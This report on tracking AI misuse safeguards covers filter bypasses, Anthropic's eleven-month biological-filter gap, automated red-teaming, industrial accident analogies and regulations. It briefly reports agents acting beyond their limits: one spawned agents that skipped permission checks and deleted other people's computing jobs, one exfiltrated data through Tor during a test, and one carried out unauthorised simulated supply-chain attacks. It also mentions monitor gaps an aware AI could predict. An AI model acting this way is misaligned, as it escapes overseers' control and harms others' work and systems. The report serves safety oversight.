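Human red-teaming is slow. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight bounty questions with each of three generations of the filters, for 24 pairs in total. The automated system beat the best human entry on 23 pairs and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

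Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and judged that it had succeeded. It plans to publish more details, but in its short announcement it does not give a miss rate or explain how it scored the entries, what the system cost to run, or whether the system had learned from earlier human jailbreaks. Beating the best human entry could mean getting a complete set of dangerous instructions, or only a slightly more detailed answer than a person had managed.

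If the result holds up, developers will be able to test their filters far more often. If the three generations of filter replaced one another during the bounty period, each lasted about seven weeks on average. A bounty lasting several months might finish after the developer had replaced the filter. With a two-day test, the developer could check every new version before release, test the current one every month, and repeat the test whenever it put a new model behind the filter.

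Faster testing also makes old evidence less reassuring. If Anthropic can build a system that finds strong jailbreaks in two days, others may eventually build one too. A filter that withstood 3,000 hours of human effort might fail within days against such a system. The invented developer's October test should therefore expire early if these automated attacks become widely available, even if the filter hasn't changed.

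Developers should not rely on automated tests alone. A filter trained on the jailbreaks that a developer's automated system finds will probably do better the next time the same system attacks it, but it may not do much better against a person with a different idea. The developer could check this by continuing to pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, even if they usually find fewer than the automated system does.

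A test may find nothing because there is nothing to find or because it misses problems. Anthropic used to check a sample of its later-stage training data against its published principles for Claude's behaviour. It stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had not already caught, and a recent repeat flagged nothing. A developer could estimate how often such a check misses problems by planting known bad examples in the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

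### Reporting changes to safeguards

A developer that publishes a description of its safeguards also needs to notice when the description is no longer true. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits either to keeping its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to tracking and reporting "noteworthy changes and deviations". It will generally report these in later Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must discuss noteworthy deviations since the last one, including temporary ones, and how they affect overall risk. Anthropic's February 2026 report already had a subsection for such changes in its chapter on automated research.

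The commitment lets Anthropic change a safeguard that no longer works well, which is sensible when attackers keep adapting, but it is weaker than a promise to keep the safeguards in place. Anthropic says it should make a strong attempt to keep ongoing changes from significantly increasing risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. A filter could be off for two months, and the public might learn of it only several months later. Williams and Freund welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

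The policy does not define "noteworthy", so staff have to decide case by case. The invented developer could instead set a numeric threshold, such as any change that raises a deployment's current risk by 10%. On D2, a fall in coverage from 100% to 99.5% would almost reach that threshold. The rule would work only if someone was measuring coverage.

Anthropic also promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it introduced in 2025. It can test this by running the same attacks on the old and new filters. But if attackers improve faster than the filters, a new filter could pass that comparison and still miss more real attempts than the old one did in 2025. A register should therefore also record the miss rate against current attacks.

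## Showing the risk that returns when a safeguard is removed

Coverage counts can show that a filter is off, but neither they nor residual risk shows how much risk returns as a result. D1, the invented developer's older public model, has a residual risk of 0.01 serious incidents a year, half that of D3, the version for vetted security researchers. D1's risk is this low only because a filter stops 95% of harmful attempts. If the filter failed, D1's risk would rise to 0.2, ten times that of D3, which has no filter.

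### Three figures side by side

The register should therefore show inherent, residual and current risk side by side. Suppose that in December 2026 the developer measures D4's coverage for the first time and finds that none of the contractors' conversations pass through the filter. The invented figures below are numbers of serious misuse incidents per year.

| Deployment | Inherent risk (no filter) | Residual risk (filter works as recorded) | Current risk (D4's filter off) |
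|---|---|---|---|
| D1, older public model | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D2, newer public model | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D3, vetted researchers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D4, contractor platform | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.27 | 0.1325 | 0.18 |

D4's current risk is 20 times its residual risk. The portfolio's current risk is 0.18 against a recorded 0.1325, which is 36% more.

If a deployment's inherent risk is much higher than its residual risk, it depends heavily on its safeguards, so the developer should test them often. If its current risk is higher than its residual risk, a safeguard is off or weaker than recorded, and someone has to repair it or openly accept the extra risk.

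Staff can also use the size of that second difference to decide how fast to act. Without its filter, D4 would add about 0.044 expected incidents over eleven months, while D2 would add as many in a little over eight days. An alert about D2's filter should probably wake somebody at night, but one about D4's could wait until morning.

The current column can include only the gaps that the developer knows about. Until December, it would have shown 0.0025 for D4.

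### Piper Alpha and Bhopal

Industrial plants keep records of equipment that is out of service, but the records help only if the right people see them. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the right people did not see the records. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) describes the sequence of events that Lord Cullen's public inquiry found most likely.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that was mainly propane. On 6 July, pump A was out of use because workers were due to repair its motor coupling. Under a separate work permit, someone had also removed the pump's pressure relief valve and almost certainly closed the opening with a metal plate, which nobody had tested for leaks.

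At about 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was awaiting repair and that the work had not begun, so starting it would have seemed reasonable. They apparently did not know that its valve had been removed. The permit for the removal was in the safety office, not the control room, and was filed by trade instead of by location, so someone looking up pump A there could still have missed it. The plate in the valve's place was about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* notes that it was not readily visible from the pump. When the operators started pump A, condensate leaked past the plate and ignited. As little as 30 kilograms may have caused the first explosion.

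The valve job and the pump job each had a permit, but nothing connected the two. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its engineers kept a list of filter settings that the product teams never opened. A team about to give contractors a new model would look at D4's entry, so any bypass of D4's filter has to appear there too.

The platform's fire pumps show a different problem, which is that a bypass can have a good reason and still last too long or cover too much. The crew had set the pumps to manual start to protect divers. The danger was real, because a pipe had sucked in a diver a few years earlier, though he survived. The setting was meant to apply only while divers were in the water, but diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. Other rigs used a temporary override, and only when divers were working close to the inlets.

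On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Water had entered a storage tank and started a reaction that produced heat and gas. Several safeguards were missing that night. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes the state of four safeguards.

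| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Slow the reaction in the tank | Moved to another part of the plant |
| Scrubber | Neutralise some of the gas | Not active |
| Flare tower | Destroy the remaining gas | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water curtain | React with gas that escaped | Corroded, and too small for such a release |

The Bhopal gas leak reportedly killed close to 3,800 people immediately, and many thousands more suffered lasting illness or early death. *Bhopal gas tragedy* (Kok, Choong and colleagues, 2019) adds that operators had ignored a pressure gauge's readings and that the water curtain was not tall enough.

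Engineers Ireland's *Bhopal gas tragedy*, a version of the same article, concludes that any one of the safety measures could have prevented the disaster if it had worked properly. This conclusion is probably too strong. The water curtain could not have handled a release of this size even in good condition. The scrubber's liquid was warm the next morning, which suggests that it had reacted with some of the gas without stopping the release. Refrigeration is the measure most likely to have prevented the disaster, because it would have slowed the reaction at the start.

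The safeguards were all missing at once because of shared causes. The National Research Council cites reports of staff cuts, high turnover, poor maintenance and a lack of response to problems inspectors had found. A manager who assumed that the safeguards would fail independently would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing all four together.

Someone who approves a bypass may reasonably expect the remaining safeguards to be enough. If the invented developer added a second filter to D2, the deployment's risk would fall to 0.06 incidents a year. Without the new filter, the risk would be 0.1. Without the original one, it would be 0.2, because the new filter misses 10% of all harmful attempts when it works alone. Two managers who each approved one of these bypasses would expect to add 0.04 and 0.14 incidents a year. If both filters were off in the same week, the rate that week would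 be 2 incidents a year, 1.94 more than with both on.

thezvi describes a small incident of this kind at Anthropic, drawing on the August 2026 report. An employee whose AI use the company was not monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents skipped the usual permission checks, so neither safeguard could stop them. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

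### What to record about a bypass

Every open bypass needs a record of why it exists, who approved it, what protects the deployment in the meantime and when it ends. The developer also needs one list of all open bypasses, because neither manager in the D2 example could have seen the danger from their own paperwork. The invented developer's list might look like this.

| | D4, shared filter | D4, misuse monitoring | Internal model, monitoring of agents |
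|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Flag for staff testing also covers contractors | Same flag | New software on one cluster does not yet send logs |
| Approver | None; discovered 3 December | None; discovered 3 December | Head of safeguards |
| Substitute measure | Older filter, miss rate 0.2 | Nightly search of stored conversations | Agents on this cluster cannot start other agents |
| Expiry | 5 December | 5 December | 10 December |
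| Effect on risk | Adds 0.0475 incidents a year without the substitute, 0.0075 with it | Slower response to misuse | Sabotage risk not yet estimated |

The older filter would lower D4's current risk from 0.05 to 0.01, and the portfolio total from 0.18 to 0.14. The nightly search is much weaker, because staff would see a dangerous answer only after the contractor had read it. Each substitute should have its own estimated miss rate. Otherwise, readers may see "mitigated" in the register and not realize that the substitute does very little.

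The recorded reason for bypassing a safeguard has to be specific enough for someone to tell when it no longer applies. "Divers in the water" is specific enough, but "operational needs" is not. The record should also state which users or traffic the bypass covers, so that an exemption for one customer is not extended to a region without anyone noticing.

The person who wants the bypass should not be the one who approves it. The head of consumer products hears from every customer whose harmless question D2's filter has blocked, so they are badly placed to judge how long the filter should stay off. The approver should also have to review the other open bypasses before signing.

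On the expiry date, the software should restore the safeguard automatically unless somebody renews the bypass. If everyone forgets the bypass, a customer may complain about blocked questions, but the deployment does not stay exposed. Repeated renewals, which the bypass of Piper Alpha's fire pumps would soon have needed, are a sign that a bypass is really a permanent change, and the developer should assess it as one.

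Engineers may resent another form, and some will avoid it by making changes without telling anyone. The developer can reduce both problems by having its software open a record whenever someone sets a flag that disables a safeguard. The engineer would then only have to fill in the reason and find an approver. This would still miss a flag that doesn't work as its designers intended, as happened at Anthropic.

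### Anthropic's missing filters

D4 resembles the platforms on which contractors rated answers from Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges there with the biological-weapons filters off. The internal flag that turned off the filters also disabled logging, so nothing reached the staff who would have investigated.

The Next Web reports that outside vendors vetted the contractors, and that many of these vendors had no process that could have stopped even CB-1 threat actors, Anthropic's term for the less sophisticated people it worries about. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just choose between prepared answers. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

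After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for biological content. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same systems. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same counts.

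Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This seems plausible, but the review was weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker was most likely to be. Someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get dangerous answers would have produced transcripts that looked like everyone else's, and staff read only 30 of the 378. Even if all 30 were innocent, as many as one in ten of the rest could have been worrying. A small team could have read the other 348 in perhaps a few days. The press accounts also do not give the search's miss rate.

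People try to abuse Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a period that overlaps with the last months of the gap.

Anthropic also corrected its record. In February, while the filters were still off on these platforms, it rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the risk in February was low rather than very low. A register should allow the same kind of correction by keeping one history of what staff believed the risk was at the time and another of what they later learned it had been. Comparing the two would show how long gaps usually last before someone notices them.

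A developer could use that history to allow for gaps it has not found. Anthropic said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues", and thezvi agreed that this was the right concern. Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 1% chance on any day that D2's filter is off without anyone knowing. D2's expected risk is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.119 incidents a year, or 19% more than the register shows. The 1% is a guess, but a developer that leaves it out is assuming the filter is never off unnoticed.

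A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, after a tip from outside the company. A few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used it outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without filters to block biological questions. According to The Next Web, nobody obtained model weights or customer data, or broke into the company's core networks. thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and thought the risk low. He would worry more that someone had used the answers to train another model.

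Anthropic contained this incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but those 90 minutes were a tiny part of the time the route was open. A developer can usually reduce the harm from such a failure much more by discovering it sooner than by repairing it faster.

Both failures also affect how a developer should interpret reports of successful attacks. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have got around the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route where the filters were off, rather than found a jailbreak. A miss rate from red-teaming does not account for that possibility.

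### Planned, accidental and permanent removal

A developer sometimes removes a safeguard on purpose. D3 has no filter because security researchers need answers that a filter would block, so the developer relies on vetting the researchers instead. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic calls two configurations of the same model, are a real example. A developer can also loosen a safeguard, as Anthropic did in 2026 with the biology safeguards on one of its public models, according to The Next Web. If the invented developer loosened D2's filter to block fewer harmless questions, and the miss rate rose from 5% to 8%, D2's risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.16.

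When such a change is permanent, residual risk should change too, because the record now describes a weaker safeguard. This makes it easy to hide a problem. For example, the developer could decide in December that D4 had never needed a filter and raise its residual risk to 0.05. Residual and current risk would match again, so the warning would disappear even though the contractors still had the same access. The entry should therefore keep the old figure beside the new one and name the person who accepted the increase.

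When someone accidentally removes a safeguard, the residual risk figure should stay the same, because it shows the level the developer has to get back to. Only the current risk figure should rise, starting from the date of the removal rather than the date staff discovered it.

If someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them, the developer can't bring the risk back to its earlier level the way it could by repairing a faulty flag. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's other safeguards and train it further so that it refuses less. The yearly risk continues for as long as the copy is useful to attackers.

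Theft could lower the total risk recorded in the register unless the developer adds a row for the stolen copy. Suppose somebody steals the newer model and shares it, and 50 of the 200 people a year who would have tried to misuse D2 use the copy instead. D2's residual risk falls from 0.1 to 0.075 because it receives fewer attempts. But the stolen copy leads to 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 incidents a year, nearly four times the whole portfolio's recorded risk. The row for the copy should stay in the register after the developer retires D2.

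The chance of theft depends on how well the weights are secured. thezvi writes that in August 2026 Anthropic was still applying only its ASL-3 protections, which do not cover attacks by nation states, and that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. A register can express this risk as the yearly chance of theft multiplied by the harm the copy would cause over its useful life. If the chance were 2% a year and the copy caused 0.5 incidents a year for four years, theft would add 0.04 expected incidents for each year that the weights were at risk, about as much as eleven months without D4's filter. The register should also show the chance and the harm separately, because an actual theft would be much worse than that small average suggests.

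### Testing with the safeguards off

A developer cannot measure a model's inherent risk while the model's filter is on. If the model gives no useful answer to a dangerous request, testers cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the filter blocked the answer. Testers therefore need access to the model without the filter.

As a trusted partner, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can switch off developers' filters and connect models to the open internet in its cybersecurity tests, so that the conditions resemble what a capable human attacker could arrange. In September 2026, it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install.

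Such a result belongs in the inherent column only if the filters were off, so a register should record the conditions of each test. Simulated targets may also affect a model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often a customer's copy of Astra would do the same. UK AISI switched the filters off for a separate test in July, and said the combination of conditions did not reflect how the public could use such models. The September result is still useful for planning, because it suggests that OpenAI should not rely on Astra to stay within its instructions if another safeguard fails.

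Tests without safeguards can be dangerous too. In UK AISI's July test, agents had to break into three connected simulated networks, and their instructions listed systems that were off limits. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began to review what the agent had done. OpenAI says investigators identified 19 events, two involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. On 1 October, UK AISI described the security changes it had since made and the work that remained.

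A developer should treat a test that requires turning off a model's filters as a planned bypass, with an end date and substitute measures. The rapid response in July depended on monitoring outside the model, which still worked when the filters were off. Such tests rarely require turning off the monitoring too.

Tests of this kind matter most before a developer releases an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take the weights back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a proper assessment has to include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. Besides removing its refusals, an attacker could train it to become better at causing harm.

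Before OpenAI released an open-weight model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested its worst-case risks by training it further in biology and cybersecurity, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of text. After this training, the model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level of risk in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the modified model had not reached High, and the findings contributed to the decision to release the original model.

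This is a much better basis for the inherent figure than testing the model as released. OpenAI probably has better training tools than nearly any attacker, so its attempt is a reasonable approximation of the worst case in 2025. But the weights will remain available while training methods improve, so someone may later get more capability out of them than OpenAI did. The inherent risk of an open-weight model therefore needs a review date, even though the model never changes.

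OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities available. Such evidence about marginal risk can justify a long series of small increases in capability. Five releases that each raised the best open model's score by 10% would together raise it by 61%.

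In the register, an open-weight model should have the same figure in all three columns for any safeguard that a user can remove. The developer may ship a filter with the weights, and honest companies may well use it, but it won't stop someone who has decided to build a weapon.

### Deciding what to publish

The complete table would be useful to an attacker. The difference between inherent and residual risk shows which filter is most worth defeating, and the list of open bypasses shows where an attack would meet no filter. Developers should not publish any open bypass that outsiders could use.

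The case for secrecy is much weaker once the developer closes the gap. Anthropic published the details of its missing filters in August, about four months after the gap ended, partly to prompt other developers to check for the same problem. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. An attacker could read the account and look for a job rating another company's models, so a developer might want to warn its competitors privately first. But the idea is not hard to think of, and publishing the account probably helps attackers less than it helps the companies that check their own safeguards.

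Anthropic redacts text from its public risk reports if it expects the text to increase the risk of misuse, or if the text is commercially sensitive and publishing it would not bring enough public benefit. It gives the full text to an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the argument and to technical employees more broadly, and promises it to some outside reviewers, who also comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages that the public could not read and on answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark where their conclusions relied on private evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting a company's assessment of itself.

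A developer can redact too much. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report's section on misalignment, with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, one criticism in the review was that Anthropic had completely removed one of the most informative incidents, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. An AI model is not an independent reviewer of its own developer, as the review acknowledged, but the suggestion is good. For D4, the developer could publish that a filter had been off on one route for eleven months and that total misuse risk had been 36% higher than recorded, without naming the route or the flag.

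A developer can also redesign some safeguards to make them easier to describe publicly. Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal monitors checks a 25% sample of certain work by agents, and that its monitoring omits some activity in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. Future models may learn these details from their training data. thezvi recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of review. A developer that did so could publish the percentages without revealing to any person or AI which outputs will go unreviewed.

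The invented developer could give its board and outside reviewers all three columns and the list of open bypasses. It could publish the portfolio totals, along with an account of each serious bypass once it was closed. It would also need a deadline for disclosing each bypass to the public in general terms, even if the repair was unfinished. Otherwise, it could delay disclosure by leaving a filter off.

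## Updating the register when a model or a rule changes

A register also goes out of date even when nothing has gone wrong. The developer releases models, connects them to tools, retrains filters and admits new users, and any of these changes can quickly make a correct entry wrong.

### Management of change

On 1 June 1974, an explosion at a chemical works near Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. About two months earlier, staff had removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe. They had drawn the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody had properly checked the design. The plant's works engineer had left, and the company had not yet replaced him.

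Engineers try to prevent such accidents through *management of change*, which requires someone to assess and approve a change before anyone makes it. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119 in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations) makes this mandatory for American plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The regulation covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and guidance attached to it adds revised computer programs and altered alarms. The only exception is a *replacement in kind*, which satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump of the same type.

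Before making a change, the plant has to consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it would alter, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Employers choose the approvers. The guidance suggests that one authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a small, well-understood change. A complex change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

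Before the plant restarts, the written records must be ready and workers must have learned about any change that affects their jobs. If the change alters the plant's safety information, such as its diagrams or pressure limits, the employer updates that information and carries out a safety review before bringing in any hazardous chemicals. Temporary changes go through the same process and need a time limit because, according to the guidance, they tend to become permanent.

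Changes to an organisation can count too. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter if I Don't Run a Refinery* cites a 2009 memorandum from OSHA, the agency that enforces the rule, under which staffing changes, reorganisations and budget revisions may need a review. The vacant post at Flixborough was this kind of change. If the invented AI developer halved the team that retrains its filter, the developer might no longer recover from a new jailbreak within 48 hours, even though nobody had changed the filter.

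Besides reviews of individual changes, the rule requires a team to update the whole hazard analysis at least every five years and confirm that it matches the plant as it now runs. The team must include someone with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis.

A full reassessment of the register every six months seems reasonable for an AI developer. Five years between reassessments would be far too long, since Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, and its most capable model changed more than once in that time.

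### A procedure for AI deployments

An AI developer may make dozens of changes a day, so it needs its own version of the exception for replacements in kind. Moving the same filter to a new server with the same settings would probably qualify. A retrained filter should not, even if it passes the same test as the old one. Unlike pumps that meet the same specification, which do much the same thing, two filters that each miss 5% of harmful attempts may miss different ones, and an attacker who failed against the old filter can try again against the new one.

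For other changes, the developer needs to know which record to correct first and which rows to reopen.

| Change | Record to update first | Rows to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model | List of deployments, starting with internal use | A new row for each deployment, and the rows of any model whose users may switch |
| New tool | List of tools and data the deployment can access | Every deployment that gets the tool, including threat models that staff had ruled out |
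| Changed filter | The filter's safeguard record | Every deployment behind the filter, and the total if the filter fails |
| New user group | List of deployments | The group's own row, with its vetting and coverage, and any row its members came from |

Suppose the developer wants to let D2 run code. Someone who needs help with laboratory work might gain little from this, but a hacker could gain a lot, so the owner would need separate success rates for the two threat models. D1 can stay closed if it does not get the ability to run code.

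Changing a filter for one deployment can affect others. If the head of consumer products asks for a looser filter on D2, the head of safeguards has to work out how it would affect D4's contractors before anyone agrees to it.

Adding users can be the easiest change to overlook, because no engineer has to alter the model. In a review before the contractors joined D4, reviewers would have asked whether the contractors' conversations passed through the filter, and could have found out with a single test request.

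In each case, the person who wants the change describes it, and the safeguards team estimates the new figures. Someone who doesn't own the deployment then approves or rejects the change. If they approve it, staff update the register before engineers make the change, and on the first day someone checks that the safeguards work as described.

In an emergency, the developer can make a change before completing the form. If a jailbreak is spreading, for example, the developer should tighten the filter immediately and finish the form the next day. This exception should apply only to changes that reduce risk, because otherwise teams will call every product launch an emergency.

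### Calculating the effect of an update

Suppose the invented developer has restored D4's filter and now plans to update the newer model, which D2, D3 and D4 all use. Tests without the filter suggest that the update would raise the share of serious misuse attempts that succeed from 1% to 2%. The invented figures below are serious misuse incidents per year.

| Deployment | Before the update | After the update | After the update, with a better filter |
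|---|---|---|---|
| D1, older public model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0043 |
| D2, newer public model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.086 |
| D3, vetted researchers | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D4, contractor platform | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0022 |
| Total | 0.1325 | 0.255 | 0.1325 |
| Total if the filter fails everywhere | 2.27 | 4.34 | 4.34 |

The update raises residual risk from 0.1325 to 0.255 incidents a year. The developer could try to reverse this by improving the filter. Without it, D1, D2 and D4 would together have 4.3 incidents a year. D3 has 0.04 however good the filter is, because its users do not go through it. The miss rate therefore has to satisfy:

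*4.3 × miss rate + 0.04 = 0.1325*

The answer is about 2.2%, less than half the current 5%.

Even if the developer achieves this, its risks will differ from those it started with. D3's risk has doubled, and its share of the total has risen from 15% to 30%. The portfolio also depends more on the filter, since a jailbreak that defeated the filter everywhere would now lead to 4.34 incidents a year instead of 2.27. An approver who saw only the totals, both 0.1325, would miss these changes.

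The developer could instead keep D3 on the old version of the model until it tightens its vetting of researchers. The filter's miss rate would then have to fall only to about 2.6%.

The developer also has to show that the better filter exists. To be about 95% confident that the miss rate is 2.2% or lower, it would need roughly 13 or fewer misses in 1,000 simulated attempts, compared with 50 in October's test. Until a test achieves this, the register should list the update's expected risk as 0.255, and the approver should use that figure to decide.

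Filters cannot compensate for rising capability indefinitely. If the success rate doubled again, to 4%, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.6%. After one more doubling, D3 alone would have 0.16 incidents a year, so even a perfect filter could not bring the total back to 0.1325.

### Many small steps

A gradual doubling is harder to notice than a sudden one. Suppose the developer updates the newer model once a month, and each update raises the success rate by 8%. After nine updates, the rate has doubled. If the rules require a full assessment only when an update raises risk by at least 10% over the previous version, none of these updates requires one.

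Better testing of each update would not necessarily help. The developer would need about 250,000 simulated attempts with each version to reliably distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 1.08%, but only about 2,300 with each to distinguish 1% from 2%. Testers could therefore find no clear difference between any version and the one before it, even if the newest differed clearly from the first.

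Small changes can also come from different teams. If the success rate, the number of attempts and the miss rate each rise by 8%, D2's risk rises by 26%, even though each team stayed below the limit.

The remedy is to compare every update with a fixed *baseline*, the deployment as it was at the last full assessment, and to limit the total change since then. If each monthly update raised a deployment's risk by 8%, the third would exceed a cumulative limit of 25% and require a new assessment, because the increases compound to about 26%. The developer would have to keep the baseline model available to run new tests on both versions. Otherwise, a higher score might only mean that the testers had become more skilled.

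A developer could get around this limit by reassessing often and accepting a little more risk each time. Three successive 25% increases would nearly double the risk. The developer therefore needs a fixed limit alongside the baseline, such as a ceiling of 0.2 incidents a year for the portfolio that only the board can raise.

Anthropic's policy used to have a cumulative trigger. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Two successive doublings would together have triggered an assessment, even if neither seemed important. Effective compute was a crude measure, because a new tool can make a model more dangerous without any extra training.

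In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that version 3.0 of the policy dropped the effective compute trigger in February 2026. He describes the replacement as a comparison between a new model and the last Risk Report. Such a comparison takes much less work than assessing the model from scratch, but a series of them can hide a gradual rise in risk unless someone also compares the latest model with the first.

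Ratings in words make a rise in risk harder to see. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the misalignment risk from Anthropic's models in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in a later assessment still called the risk very low, but higher than before. Readers can tell that the risk rose within the "very low" band, but not how far it rose overall or how close it came to the top of that band.

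### What policies and laws require

Developers' own policies and, increasingly, the law also require them to update their assessments. The four sets of rules below differ in what prompts an update and in how they treat models that only staff can use.

| Rules | Regular review | Earlier update | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk |
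| EU Code of Practice | Report on each of the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | Reason to doubt that the model's risk is still acceptable | Covers development before release, for models bound for the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Framework every year | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plan every year | Serious incidents | Scope includes models developed or operated in the state |

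Anthropic publishes an analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. A system card can count as such an analysis, so each new card can raise the capability level that later models are compared against. The test is based only on capability, so if Anthropic loosened a filter or gave an existing model to a riskier group of users, the change could wait until the next Risk Report, which would cover it if it was noteworthy.

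A newly released model could go about seven months before appearing in a Risk Report, because a report can be 30 days out of date when it appears and the next may follow six months later. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August 2026 report described the situation as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance so that staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. This is a reasonable way to get a more careful report, but the register behind the report has to be more current.

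The EU's AI Act applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. According to METR (2026), signatories to the Code's safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. It must update the report if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before offering the changed model on the market, a requirement close to management of change in a chemical plant.

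The Code requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must show that the new model creates no materially different risks, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and has no known differences likely to raise the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, though the Code also accepts some models that were on the market before its publication. This partly solves the problem of small increases in risk adding up across models, because a developer cannot keep comparing each new model with one that was itself excused from full assessment.

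Signatories to the Code are also expected to set points during a model's development and use at which they will run evaluations. An outline framework from METR (2025) separates triggers for full evaluations from those for lighter ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, so a deployment like D1 could have the oldest paperwork in the portfolio.

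California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as this report and that large developers must review their safety frameworks every year. If a large developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

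Internal use has a separate schedule. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* explains that large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the office. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but a California Assembly analysis records that legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential.

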